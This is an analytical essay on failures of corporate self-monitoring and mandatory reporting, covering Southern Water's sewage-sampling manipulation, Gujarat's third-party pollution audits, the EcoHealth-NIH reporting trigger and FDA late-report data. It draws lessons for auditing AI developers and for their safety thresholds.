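DuPont had blood test results that it did not send to the EPA. A firm that takes its own measurements can also arrange its testing so that it never gets a bad result. Sewage companies in England have been able to do this since 2009. Until then the Environment Agency, which issues their permits, sampled the treated water leaving their works. Under operator self-monitoring, which replaced this, each company takes and tests the samples and sends the agency the results.

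Breaching a permit is a crime, and Ofwat, the regulator that limits what water companies may charge, cuts a company's revenue if too many of its works fail. In February 2008 Ofwat fined Southern Water, which serves the south-east coast, £20.3 million for deliberately misreporting data on customer service, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*. Regulators therefore already had a reason to doubt the company's figures when it began to sample its own sewage works less than a year later.

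### A missing sample counted as a pass

The scheme had safeguards. From 2010 the Environment Agency's guidance told companies to keep sampling dates secret from the staff who ran the works. If a sampler found no water to sample, which can happen legitimately at a small works at quiet times of day, the guidance asked for a photograph with the date and time. The agency then assumed the sample would have passed and did not require another.

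Ofwat (2019) describes how Southern Water's staff exploited this rule. Upcoming sampling dates leaked, partly because employees circulated lists of them. When staff expected a works to fail, they made sure no water was flowing out by taking wastewater away in tankers, recirculating treated water inside the works, diverting the flow into storm tanks, or switching off the pumping stations upstream. The sampler could then take a genuine photograph of a dry outlet. Some employees felt that senior managers were pressing them to do this.

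The same trick would have achieved much less under a second sampling programme, which the companies had to run under European rules on urban wastewater. In that programme, an automatic sampler collects a little water every 15 minutes for 24 hours, and the sample is valid if it contains at least 72 of the 96 portions. Staff would have had to stop the flow for more than six hours to invalidate the sample, and the company would then have had to sample on another day.

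Southern Water later went back through all 584 occasions between 2010 and 2017 when its samplers had found no flow. It compared them with tanker records and instrument readings, and classed 99 as very probably artificial and another 71 as probably so. That is only about 21 a year, but it changed the company's record a good deal:

| Year | Works the company reported as failing | Failing works after counting the suspect events |
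|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 4 |

Ofwat calculated that the company had avoided £75 million in performance penalties, an average of about £440,000 per suspect event. Many of the events probably did not affect the penalties, but managers still had a strong financial reason to hire a few tankers for a day.

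### How regulators found out

In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating Southern Water's data. Ofwat opened its own investigation, and in June 2017 it used a legal power to demand board papers, minutes and records from the treatment works. While collecting this material in November, the company found emails about the sampling. It hired outside lawyers, who ran search terms such as "no flow" through about three million emails and attachments. The company told Ofwat about the emails in March 2018.

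In July 2026 the company said that an internal investigation had uncovered the failures and that it had reported them as soon as it identified them (Reuters, *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing*, 2026). That account is generous, because the company began the investigation in response to a demand it could not lawfully refuse, and about four months passed before it told Ofwat, though it may have told the Environment Agency sooner. Still, the company did hand over the lawyers' report. As with DuPont, the evidence was in the company's files, and without the report Ofwat would have had trouble proving much, because an inspector who looks at a dry outlet cannot tell where the water went.

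### What the false record cost

Ofwat concluded in 2019 that Southern Water had deliberately misreported its performance. The company had to pay £126 million in penalties and rebates, the largest package Ofwat had ever imposed. But £91.2 million of this only recovered penalties the company had avoided, adjusted for the delay. Ofwat set the punishment itself at £37.7 million, all but £3 million of which took the form of benefits to customers.

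Under the earlier formula for when reporting pays, a company that expected to give back £91.2 million and pay a further £37.7 million if caught would gain from cheating unless the chance of discovery was above about 71%. The largest penalty Ofwat could have imposed, 10% of the turnover of the company's wastewater business, would have lowered this threshold only to about 62%. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the criminal law.

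Criminal charges over the sampling came much later, in July 2026, when the Environment Agency announced that it was prosecuting the company for breaches of its permits. It was also prosecuting the former chief executive, Matthew Wright, and three other former employees for conspiracy to defraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. No court has yet tried these allegations. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Southern Water CEO Charged with Faking Tests to Dodge £45m Fines* quotes Wright's solicitor as saying that he "denies all wrongdoing".

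Wright had argued that the agency could prosecute only environmental offences, not fraud. The High Court rejected this in *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court* (Popplewell, 2026), reasoning that prosecuting people for manipulating the regulatory system helps the agency prevent the pollution they meant to hide. If Wright had won, the agency would have had to persuade another prosecutor to take the case. Even without that step, the charges became public more than eight years after the company found the emails. Prosecution is so slow and uncertain that a manager deciding whether to hide a bad result might reasonably think she would never face it.

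### The £90 million fine

Southern Water received its best-known penalty, a £90 million fine, in a separate case in July 2021, after pleading guilty to 51 counts of discharging untreated sewage into the sea off Kent and Hampshire between 2010 and 2015. The 6,971 discharges lasted 61,704 hours in total.

In *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited*, the sentencing judge (Johnson 2021) found that the company had concentrated on the measurements that raised its income and neglected its other duties. A manager had told investigators that "end of pipe compliance", meaning the quality of the treated water, had "always been king". At the Eastchurch works on the Isle of Sheppey, for example, the treated water had not breached a numerical limit for at least ten years. But somebody had fixed a board across the inlet channel, so the works treated perhaps 100 to 130 litres per second instead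 of the 219 that its permit required. The rest went to storm tanks, which overflowed into a creek. Untreated sewage escaped 257 times in six years, but the company consistently reported to the agency that there had been no spills. The samples at the outlet were probably accurate, but they measured only the water that the works had treated.

Johnson was sure that the directors knew their systems were wholly inadequate and deliberately failed to fix them. He did not blame a few rogue employees; staff at many works had reported the problems to their managers and got nowhere. When the Environment Agency investigated, employees refused to hand over documents or answer questions, and said that managers or the company's solicitor had told them to refuse. Three of them were convicted of obstruction.

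The company claimed credit for reporting itself, but the judge refused it because no report from the company had started the investigation. At Eastchurch, an officer saw the storm tanks overflowing during a visit in 2014. At Whitstable, routine shellfish tests, which were independent of the company, found high levels of faecal bacteria and led officers to a 20-hour discharge that the company had not reported.

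To set the fine, Johnson started from £99 million for the offences, added £36 million for the estimated benefit to the company, and took off a third for the guilty pleas. He chose a large sum because earlier fines, of up to £2 million, had changed nothing. It is hard to say whether the larger fine changed the company's behaviour. He imposed it on 9 July 2021, and the company has since admitted discharging untreated sewage between 31 July and 23 August of that year, according to the Environment Agency's *Southern Water admits sea pollution* (2026). But the company could not have repaired its pumps in three weeks, so this is weak evidence that the fine failed. Five years later, Johnson saw slight signs of improvement.

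### A late report that may have lowered the fine

At the time, he was sentencing the company again, for discharges at Margate and Broadstairs between 2019 and 2021. In July 2019, heavy rain and a failed alarm led to one of these discharges, of about 11,500 cubic metres of untreated sewage. The permit gave the company 24 hours to notify the authorities. The company sent a first report after about eight hours, but the Environment Agency did not get an effective one until 32 hours had passed, by which time the tide had come in and gone out twice.

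By then nobody could establish how much sewage had reached the beach. Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water*, accepted that the failure to report might partly explain the lack of evidence. But under the criminal standard of proof he could find only minor harm, and he fined the company about £604,000 for that discharge. The next harm category up, which the agency wanted, would have meant a fine of about £1.64 million on his own scale. He imposed no separate penalty for the late notice because he fined the company only once for each event.

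Reporting late may therefore have saved the company about £1 million. Any reporting duty has this weakness when evidence can be lost before the report is made, for example if an AI company overwrote its logs before telling anyone about an incident. A legislature could remove the advantage of reporting late, at least for civil penalties, by presuming the more serious level of harm when a late report makes the true level impossible to establish.

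### Monitors that run all the time

Continuous monitors, which in England record when a storm overflow starts and stops, are harder to avoid than a sampler who visits once a month. About 7% of storm overflows had one in 2010, and all did by the end of 2023. Environment Agency figures for that year show 464,056 spills, lasting about 3.6 million hours in total. Much of the rise over earlier years came from wet weather and from new monitors at overflows that had not been measured before, so the figures do not show that companies were polluting more.

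A monitor of this kind does not record how much sewage escaped, so some of the spills it counts may be very small. It also does not record whether the permit allowed a spill. To find that out, someone has to compare the spill with the amount the works was treating at the time. Ofwat had Southern Water do this for ten of its works, which spilled 599 times in 2016 and 999 times in 2018. In each year from 2016 to 2018, between 71% and 80% of the spills broke the permit because the works was treating less than it should have been.

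Automatic monitors prevent companies from preparing for a visit, but the companies own these monitors too, and someone still has to check them. Southern Water found 182 problems with monitoring at its treatment works, and an outside consultant judged that its spill data for 2016 and 2017 could be wrong by up to 25%.

In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by Jon Cunliffe, recommended an overhaul of self-monitoring, with more automatic measurement, outside assurance and inspection. The government went further and promised to end self-monitoring, but as of July 2026 it had not done so. The Environment Agency's *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* says the government "will develop" the replacement, called Open Monitoring.

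In the meantime the agency has tightened the old system. A company must now reschedule a sample if the sampler finds no flow, which closes the loophole that Southern Water used. This rule would have cost very little to introduce in 2009. Agency staff also accompany some of the companies' samplers, and in 2026 the agency began taking its own samples to compare with the companies' results.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

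Another solution is to have somebody other than the firm take the measurement. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this since 1996, when its High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. An outside auditor visits the factory several times, measures what comes out of its chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution board, which can close the factory or cut off its water and electricity. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports too many violations may not be hired again.

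Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Ordinary audit | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
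| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agree | Fixed in advance, and well above the usual price |
| Back-checks | None that affect the auditor | Independent engineers repeat a random sample of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The ordinary audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. When independent engineers measured the same kind of chimney at those factories, 59% exceeded it. The auditors therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 offenders.

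Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and very few were above it. Only about a fifth of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The rest were spread widely, with some far below the limit and many far above it. The auditors' cluster was suspicious but would not have proved fraud on its own, because factories might have adjusted their equipment to run just inside the limit. If they had, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The auditors were evidently writing down numbers that would pass. They had no reason to invent lower ones, since a factory gained nothing from being well inside the limit.

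Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. This is a moderate effect, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the board kept those for extreme violations. In 2015 the board wrote random assignment into its rules.

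### Five changes at once

The experiment is unusually strong evidence that the combined changes worked, but it cannot show which of them was responsible. If it was the back-checks, a regulator could let companies keep hiring their own auditors and spend its money on repeating some of the auditors' measurements. If it was the auditors' independence from the client, the regulator could skip the back-checks. If it was the higher fee, the regulator might need neither reform, since the old auditors may have been inventing numbers only because they were paid too little to take measurements.

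Many auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly on the factories assigned to them than on those that had hired them. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest or more skilful people. The effect of the bonus is hard to separate from that of the back-checks, because the bonus began only in the second year, when auditors had already had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. Two years is also too short to show whether factories would eventually find ways to bribe auditors they had not chosen.

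The drop in pollution also depended on the board. Factories cleaned up because they expected the board to act on an honest report. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists worked with the board to double the rate of inspections at some factories. The extra inspections found more violations but had little effect on average emissions, because most were at factories whose violations were too small for the board to punish.

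### What carries over to auditing AI developers

An auditor hired by the AI developer it audits has the same conflict of interest as one hired by a Gujarati factory. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the result, but the ordinary audits in Gujarat went wrong without such fees, because auditors wanted to be hired again the next year. The pressure may be worse in AI, because there are far fewer developers than factories, and losing one client may cost an auditor a large part of its income. An evaluator embedded in the company would see more than a visitor, but would face the same pressure if the company could end the arrangement.

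A state could copy the central pool fairly easily. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the administrative costs of their AI laws, and a state could collect audit fees the same way and appoint the auditor itself. Random assignment is harder because it needs a good number of auditors who can do the job, and few organisations can test the most capable models.

Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. Two competent teams that put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings on average, and the law sets a limit for those readings. There is no such agreed measurement of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the result depends partly on the testers' skill and effort. If the first team finds nothing and the second finds a dangerous capability, the first team may have lied, or it may have been less skilful or had less time. A bonus for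 matching the second team's result could do harm, because the surest way for two teams to agree is for both to run an easy, standard test.

Parts of an AI audit can still be checked by repeating them, just as a chimney's emissions can be measured again. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model, or read a random sample of the logs that the developer says it reviewed. It can also confirm that the auditor tested the model that the developer released. Southern Water's samplers took genuine photographs of outlets that their colleagues had emptied, and an AI auditor could be misled in a similar way if the developer chooses which version of the model to hand over. If a developer cancels a test or the test breaks down, the regulator should require it to be run again, a rule that England adopted sixteen years late for dry sewage outlets.

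## Pathogen research: a numerical trigger to stop and report

California asks AI developers whether a risk has "materially" increased, and the EPA asks chemical makers whether a study "reasonably supports" a conclusion. A company that dislikes the answer can argue about such words for a long time. A numerical threshold can also be disputed, though it should leave less room for argument. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, set a numerical threshold for a grantee's duty to stop work and report. NIH and the grantee then argued for years about whether the work had exceeded it.

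The grantee was EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. From 2014 to 2019 NIH awarded it about $3.1 million to study coronaviruses in bats. EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of this to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese government laboratory, which ran the experiments. Some experiments combined parts of different natural viruses. If one of the resulting viruses grew more than ten times as well as its natural parent, EcoHealth had to tell NIH.

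### Where the number came from

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In May 2016 NIH staff read EcoHealth's annual report and asked whether the pause covered its work. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), describes what followed. EcoHealth replied that its viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if one of them grew past a set benchmark. In July NIH ruled that the pause did not apply, and adopted the benchmark.

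EcoHealth therefore proposed its own trigger, at a moment when the proposal could help save its funding. That does not make the trigger a bad one, since EcoHealth knew the work better than NIH did. But the wording changed over the next four years:

| Document | Duty to stop | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| EcoHealth's offer, June 2016 | Stop all experiments with the virus immediately | Tell NIH immediately and help decide what to do next |
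| NIH's reply, July 2016 | Stop all experiments with the virus immediately | Send NIH the relevant data |
| Grant notice for the fifth year, June 2018 | None mentioned | Tell NIH immediately; further research may need a review by HHS |
| A separate NIH grant to EcoHealth, June 2020 | Stop all experiments immediately | Tell NIH |

It is unclear whether the 2016 duty to stop survived the 2018 wording. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2021) assumed that it did when they asked the Justice Department to look at the grant. They also described the trigger once as growth of 1,000 percent and once as a virus "1,000 percent more virulent". The clause set a limit only on growth, which is different from virulence.

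### The result and EcoHealth's two defences

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due by the end of September 2019. Lauer (2021), the NIH official in charge of outside research grants, asked for it on 23 July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it 11 days later. After reading it, NIH (2021) told a member of Congress that mice infected with a modified virus had unexpectedly become sicker than mice infected with the virus it was made from. NIH wrote that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away" and gave it five days to submit all its unpublished data.

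EcoHealth denied breaking the rule. It told PolitiFact that it had reported the data as soon as it learned of them, in its fourth-year report in April 2018. It also argued that the result had not met the trigger because the laboratory had not measured "growth" in the usual sense.

The inspector general's auditors did not judge the science. NIH's reviewers could not tell whether the two annual reports described the same experiment. The original laboratory notebooks might have settled this, and NIH says it asked for them in November 2021 (NIH 2022). EcoHealth forwarded the request to the Wuhan laboratory but got no answer. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it 18 months earlier to stop paying the laboratory.

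### Reading a noisy measurement

According to PolitiFact, there was 1,000 to 10,000 times as much of the modified virus as of the parent, which seems far beyond a tenfold limit. EcoHealth answered that the laboratory had counted copies of the viruses' genetic material, a method that also picks up dead and incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious ones. But the laboratory counted both viruses in the same way, so the true ratio would be below ten only if dead and incomplete viruses inflated the count for the modified virus at least 100 times more than the count for the parent.

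EcoHealth's other points are stronger. The gap appeared early in the experiment, but no clear difference remained by the end. The laboratory used few mice, and nobody repeated the test. The clause gave a number and a comparison with natural strains, but apparently did not specify what to count, when to count it, or how many readings to take.

Those omissions can matter more than the number. Suppose, hypothetically, that a modified virus actually grows five times as well as its parent, and that readings are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of half a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A single reading then has about a 27% chance of exceeding ten. If a laboratory takes four independent readings and any one above ten is enough to cross the threshold, the chance rises to about 72%. If it averages the four on the logarithmic scale, the chance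 falls to about 11%. A grantee that picks the rule after seeing the readings can often find one that keeps the result below the threshold, and may sincerely believe that rule is the best one.

The 2016 duty to stop could also have made a doubtful result harder to check. The obvious check is to repeat the experiment, but EcoHealth had promised to stop all experiments with the virus. A better clause would let the funder approve a supervised repeat.

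Setting a lower threshold for reporting than for stopping would also help. In the same example, a virus that really grows 20 times as well as its parent has a 27% chance of producing a single reading below ten and going unreported. If the grantee had to report anything above three, the chance of missing it would fall to about 5%. This would cause more false alarms, because a modified virus that grows no better than its parent would read above three about 17% of the time. But the grantee would only have to send an email for these alarms, not halt the project, and the funder, who could see all the readings, would make the decision at ten.

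### Reports without a reader

If EcoHealth is right about the fourth-year report, NIH had the result for three and a half years before anyone there objected. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, emailed the report to NIH staff on 25 April 2018, and EcoHealth and NIH discussed the project by phone that July. EcoHealth says nobody at NIH commented on the result. It later wrote that it had assumed NIH saw the same weaknesses in the data as EcoHealth did.

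When a funder does not reply to a report, the grantee cannot tell whether the funder agrees or nobody read it closely, and the grantee has strong reason to assume agreement. A rule could remove the doubt by requiring the funder to answer each notice by a fixed date. It could also require grantees to report dangerous results in a separate notice rather than in the middle of a routine report.

EcoHealth thought a routine report was enough. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notice, but found no evidence that NIH had ever defined the process or the deadline. Under EcoHealth's interpretation, a result from June 2018 could have gone unreported until September 2019, more than a year later. The EPA had long before defined "immediately" as a number of days for chemical makers. In December 2022, NIH promised to define its own use of the term within 90 days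 of the audit's publication.

NIH was also slow to notice that the fifth-year report was missing. Its department's rules required staff to request a late report within 30 days, and a simple automated message could have reminded them, but they took almost 22 months. NIH asked for the report in July 2021, the month after the inspector general's fieldwork began. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside scrutiny prompted the request.

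EcoHealth blamed NIH's computer system. It said that it had uploaded the report in July 2019, that the system locked it out because NIH had just renewed the grant, and that NIH didn't return its calls. Some confusion is believable, since NIH had only recently begun to require a final-year report from grantees whose funding it renewed.

But staff for House Oversight Democrats, who rejected other accusations against EcoHealth, doubted this account. On 30 July 2019 EcoHealth emailed NIH to ask about the deadline and did not mention a lockout. On 17 September Daszak told his collaborators that he still had to send the report and would "rapidly finish" a draft. NIH's forensic search found no sign of a lockout and no request for technical help. Daszak could also have emailed the report, as he had the year before. He testified that the missing report was at the back of his mind throughout.

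I find the Democrats' reading more convincing than EcoHealth's, but it does not show that anyone hid the result. If EcoHealth believed it had already reported the experiment in 2018, it had little to gain by withholding a second account. A busy organisation that had already secured its next grant may have neglected the paperwork.

### When the report comes after the work

NIH had renewed the grant on 24 July 2019, with about $660,000 for the first year. The fifth-year report wasn't due for another two months, so EcoHealth's new funding didn't depend on what NIH would learn from it. EcoHealth said its staff took the renewal, and the lack of any reminder, as signs that they had complied.

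How much relevant work went on in the meantime is uncertain. EcoHealth told NIH in April 2020 that it had not yet paid the Wuhan laboratory anything under the renewed grant, and it says nobody repeated the disputed experiment. NIH terminated the grant that month. The inspector general found that NIH had used a ground the regulations did not allow and had not told EcoHealth of its right to appeal. In July NIH reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it.

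The report did not arrive until August 2021, after the experiment had ended. The clause was supposed to let NIH decide whether the work should continue or needed new safety measures, but by then NIH could only decide whether to punish EcoHealth.

Because of the delay, both sides probably also lost the best evidence, the laboratory's notebooks. EcoHealth's staff met the laboratory's staff at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, so a request for the notebooks in the autumn of 2019 would have had a fair chance of success. By late 2021 EcoHealth could no longer get them. This may have hurt EcoHealth, because the notebooks could have supported its claim about 2018, whereas Southern Water may have benefited from the loss of evidence before its late report.

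NIH could have avoided much of this by withholding the renewal money until it had the report. A grantee that wants its next payment will file on time and make sure the funder has noticed. The same rule would work for any reporting duty tied to a later permission, but American state AI laws require almost no such permissions.

### Suspension and debarment

HHS's *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) cut EcoHealth off from new federal funding on 15 May 2024. HHS took the same step against Daszak personally six days later, according to its *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025). In January 2025 HHS made EcoHealth's exclusion final with its *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) and set the length at five years.

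The television station KTVZ reported that HHS had listed 30 pieces of information against EcoHealth, some from as early as 2013. HHS accused it of failing to monitor virus growth adequately, answering requests late, and not telling NIH that viruses "appeared to grow beyond permissible thresholds". EcoHealth strongly disagreed and said it would contest the debarment. HHS gave so many grounds that nobody can say how much the tenfold limit contributed. HHS also said only that the viruses "appeared" to exceed the limit, so it could suspend EcoHealth without first settling what the measurement meant.

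Losing government funding for five years is a far heavier penalty for an organisation that depends mainly on it than the fines were for DuPont or Southern Water. But the penalty came more than five years after the report was due, and only after NIH had overlooked the missing report for most of two years. Even a ruinous penalty may not deter a grantee that expects that much inattention.

### Who makes the first judgement now

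Under the 2017 HHS framework, staff at the funding agency screened proposals for research on dangerous enhanced pathogens and referred some to the department. A White House policy published in May 2024 instead required lead researchers to first identify whether their own projects fell within the policy, with the research institution and the funder then checking. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

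The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The order defines such research by the kinds of outcome it could produce and has no numerical trigger like EcoHealth's. NIH carried out the order by asking its grantees to search their own projects and report any that fitted the definition, so this process also began with self-identification. No new policy had appeared by the deadline in September 2025. Self-identification is very likely still the first step in 2026, because no agency has enough staff to follow every experiment it funds, and the person doing the experiment is the first to see an unexpected result.

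AI companies' safety frameworks also contain thresholds, usually for a model's ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, set one of its limits at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That is vaguer than a factor of ten, and the company has more control over it than EcoHealth had over its clause. The company writes the threshold, designs the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the capability, interprets the result and chooses whether to pause. EcoHealth's number at least needed NIH's approval, and NIH could demand the data behind it. Some companies have handled uncertain results more cautiously than the NIH clause required. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.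 A rule that requires stricter safeguards when the result is uncertain gives the company a reason to measure better. But it could also reward the company for using a weak test that seems to rule the danger out, so someone outside the company needs to judge whether the test was good enough.

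## Medical products: how many mandatory reports arrive late

The cases so far are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often firms normally obey a reporting duty. Makers of drugs and medical devices send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) so many mandatory reports that researchers can calculate how often reports arrive late across whole industries.

| Who must report | What they must report | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
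|---|---|---|---|
| Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause harm | 30 days, or five working days for some urgent risks | The maker becomes aware of the event |
| Drug makers | Side effects that are serious and not on the label | 15 days | The maker first receives the information |
| Sponsors of clinical trials | The results of most drug and device trials after the earliest phase | One year | The last participant's final visit for the trial's main measurement |

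A sponsor is the company, university or government body that runs a trial. None of these reports automatically takes a product off the market. The FDA uses the device and drug reports to decide whether to warn doctors or take other action.

### Device reports that come months late

In March 2025 the medical journal The BMJ published a study of the 30-day rule by Alexander Everhart and colleagues. They analysed about 4.4 million first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA's device database between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they counted the days between the date the manufacturer gave for learning of the event and the date the FDA received the report. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives the results:

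| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release also gives the number of late reports as over 1.2 million, which is right only if every report without a usable date was late. The manufacturers' dates show that about 600,000 reports were late. The share of all reports that were late is therefore between 13.5% and 29%, and it was 16% among those with usable dates.

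If a manufacturer omits the date it learned of an event, no one can measure how late its report was. In an interview for the Association of Health Care Journalists' article *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart suggested making this date compulsory. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its list of what a report contains includes the date of the incident but not the date it was discovered.

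Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months to arrive. Late reports also often arrived in large batches. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a glucose monitor whose maker steadily filed reports on time, then sent all its late ones in the month it recalled the device. That batch contained about 42,000 reports, or 7% of the late reports in the study.

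Three companies accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Medical Device Network, a trade publication, reports an average late rate per manufacturer of 23.4%, which is higher than the 16% for all datable reports together. This suggests that companies with few reports were late more often than companies with many, although a company whose only report was late would count as 100% late in that average.

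Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive, another trade publication, that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. If that is accurate, the company's poor figures partly reflect its effort to find and report old events. Without the review, those events would have stayed out of the database and the company would have looked more punctual. It would also have looked more punctual if it had dated its awareness from the review instead of from the original events. A ranking of late reporters, which Everhart's team proposed as one remedy, could therefore embarrass a company that searches its files more than one that doesn't.

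The study could not establish why manufacturers reported late. According to the study, some may have knowingly withheld information and others may have needed time to verify an event, but the rule makes no exception for either.

### The foam in Philips's breathing machines

More than a decade before its 2021 recall, the Dutch company Philips put foam in its breathing machines to quieten a rattle, according to PBS's *Investigation finds Philips hid safety issues with its CPAP machines for years*. The foam went into some ventilators and into CPAP machines, which blow air into the airways of people whose breathing stops during sleep. Users soon complained of black particles inside the machines, because the foam was breaking down in the path of the air they breathed.

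Philips received the first complaints in 2010. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the FDA over 11 years. Fierce Biotech reported that more than 2,500 of them were over two years old when Philips submitted them. Philips did not open a formal investigation until 2019, three years after the first known tests for the company found that the foam in its machines was degrading. In 2021 it recalled more than 15 million machines, according to MedTech Dive.

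Philips said that it did not at first believe the complaints needed reporting, and that it later submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". It also said it acted as soon as it learned how significant the problem was. The FDA thought Philips should have reported many of the complaints earlier. Philips's explanation is plausible for a complaint about dust in 2010, since the dust could have come from a dirty bedroom. It is much less plausible for the years after the tests, because companies must report malfunctions that could cause harm, even if nobody has been hurt.

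Philips did send the FDA hundreds of complaints about the machines between 2011 and 2021, but none led to a warning to doctors or patients, as ProPublica found in a separate article about the agency. The complaints Philips withheld would mainly have shown how large the pattern was, and several thousand reports of black specks suggest a faulty design rather than a single faulty machine. It is uncertain whether the FDA would have acted on the full number, given how little it did with the complaints it had.

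From April 2021 the FDA received 105,000 reports of problems associated with the foam, including 385 reports of deaths, according to MassDevice. These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone, and publicity about a recall prompts people to report. But many users had presumably noticed problems earlier without telling anyone.

Philips's case also shows that the number of late reports is a poor measure of their importance. Even if all 3,700 complaints had arrived during the period Everhart's team studied, they would have made up only about 0.6% of the late reports.

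### Drug side effects, and deaths in particular

Drug makers met their shorter deadline more often. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how long companies took to report side effects covered by the 15-day rule, using about 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014. Companies sent 160,383 of them, or about 10%, after the deadline, and nearly 40,500 of the late reports involved a patient's death, according to The Rheumatologist.

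Reports of deaths were also more likely to be late than reports of other events. A company may delay reporting a death because the report would damage sales, or because a death takes longer to investigate. BioPharma Dive quotes a researcher at Tufts University who warned that "speed shouldn't be prioritized over accuracy". That is a reasonable concern, but the rule does not require a company to establish the cause within 15 days. A report means only that somebody became ill or died after taking the drug, and the 15 days start when the company first hears of the illness or death.

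The device data show the opposite pattern. Manufacturers were late with 7.4% of death reports, 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports, counting undatable reports as on time. However, manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the 7.4% may leave out some of the worst cases. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that companies are slowest to report the worst news.

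Drug makers may have the better record partly because somebody outside the company usually knows about the side effect. About 85% of side-effect reports go to the drug company first, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, but the doctor or patient who sent the report can also go directly to the FDA. A company that suppresses a report therefore risks the FDA learning about the side effect from them.

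### Trials with a public due date

Both studies count only reports that companies eventually filed, so a company that filed nine reports on time and discarded ninety would be recorded as having no late reports.

Clinical trials are different, because sponsors have to register a trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, as well as post its results there. Anybody can then look for trials whose results are overdue. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019. They excluded trials that the law did not cover, that were not yet due, or that had official permission to report late. That left 4,209 trials with results due:

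- Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%).
- They had submitted results late for 964 (22.9%).
- They had submitted nothing for 1,523 (36.2%).

Of all the results that were due, 41% were submitted on time. The figure would have been 64% if the researchers had been able to see only the submitted results, as in the studies of drugs and devices.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record that it had collected any fines. An FDA official told them that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance without legal action.

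The FDA's approach has hardly changed since. By spring 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. As of July 2026, the agency's list of formal notices, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fines for any of the eight. When campaigners petitioned for more enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

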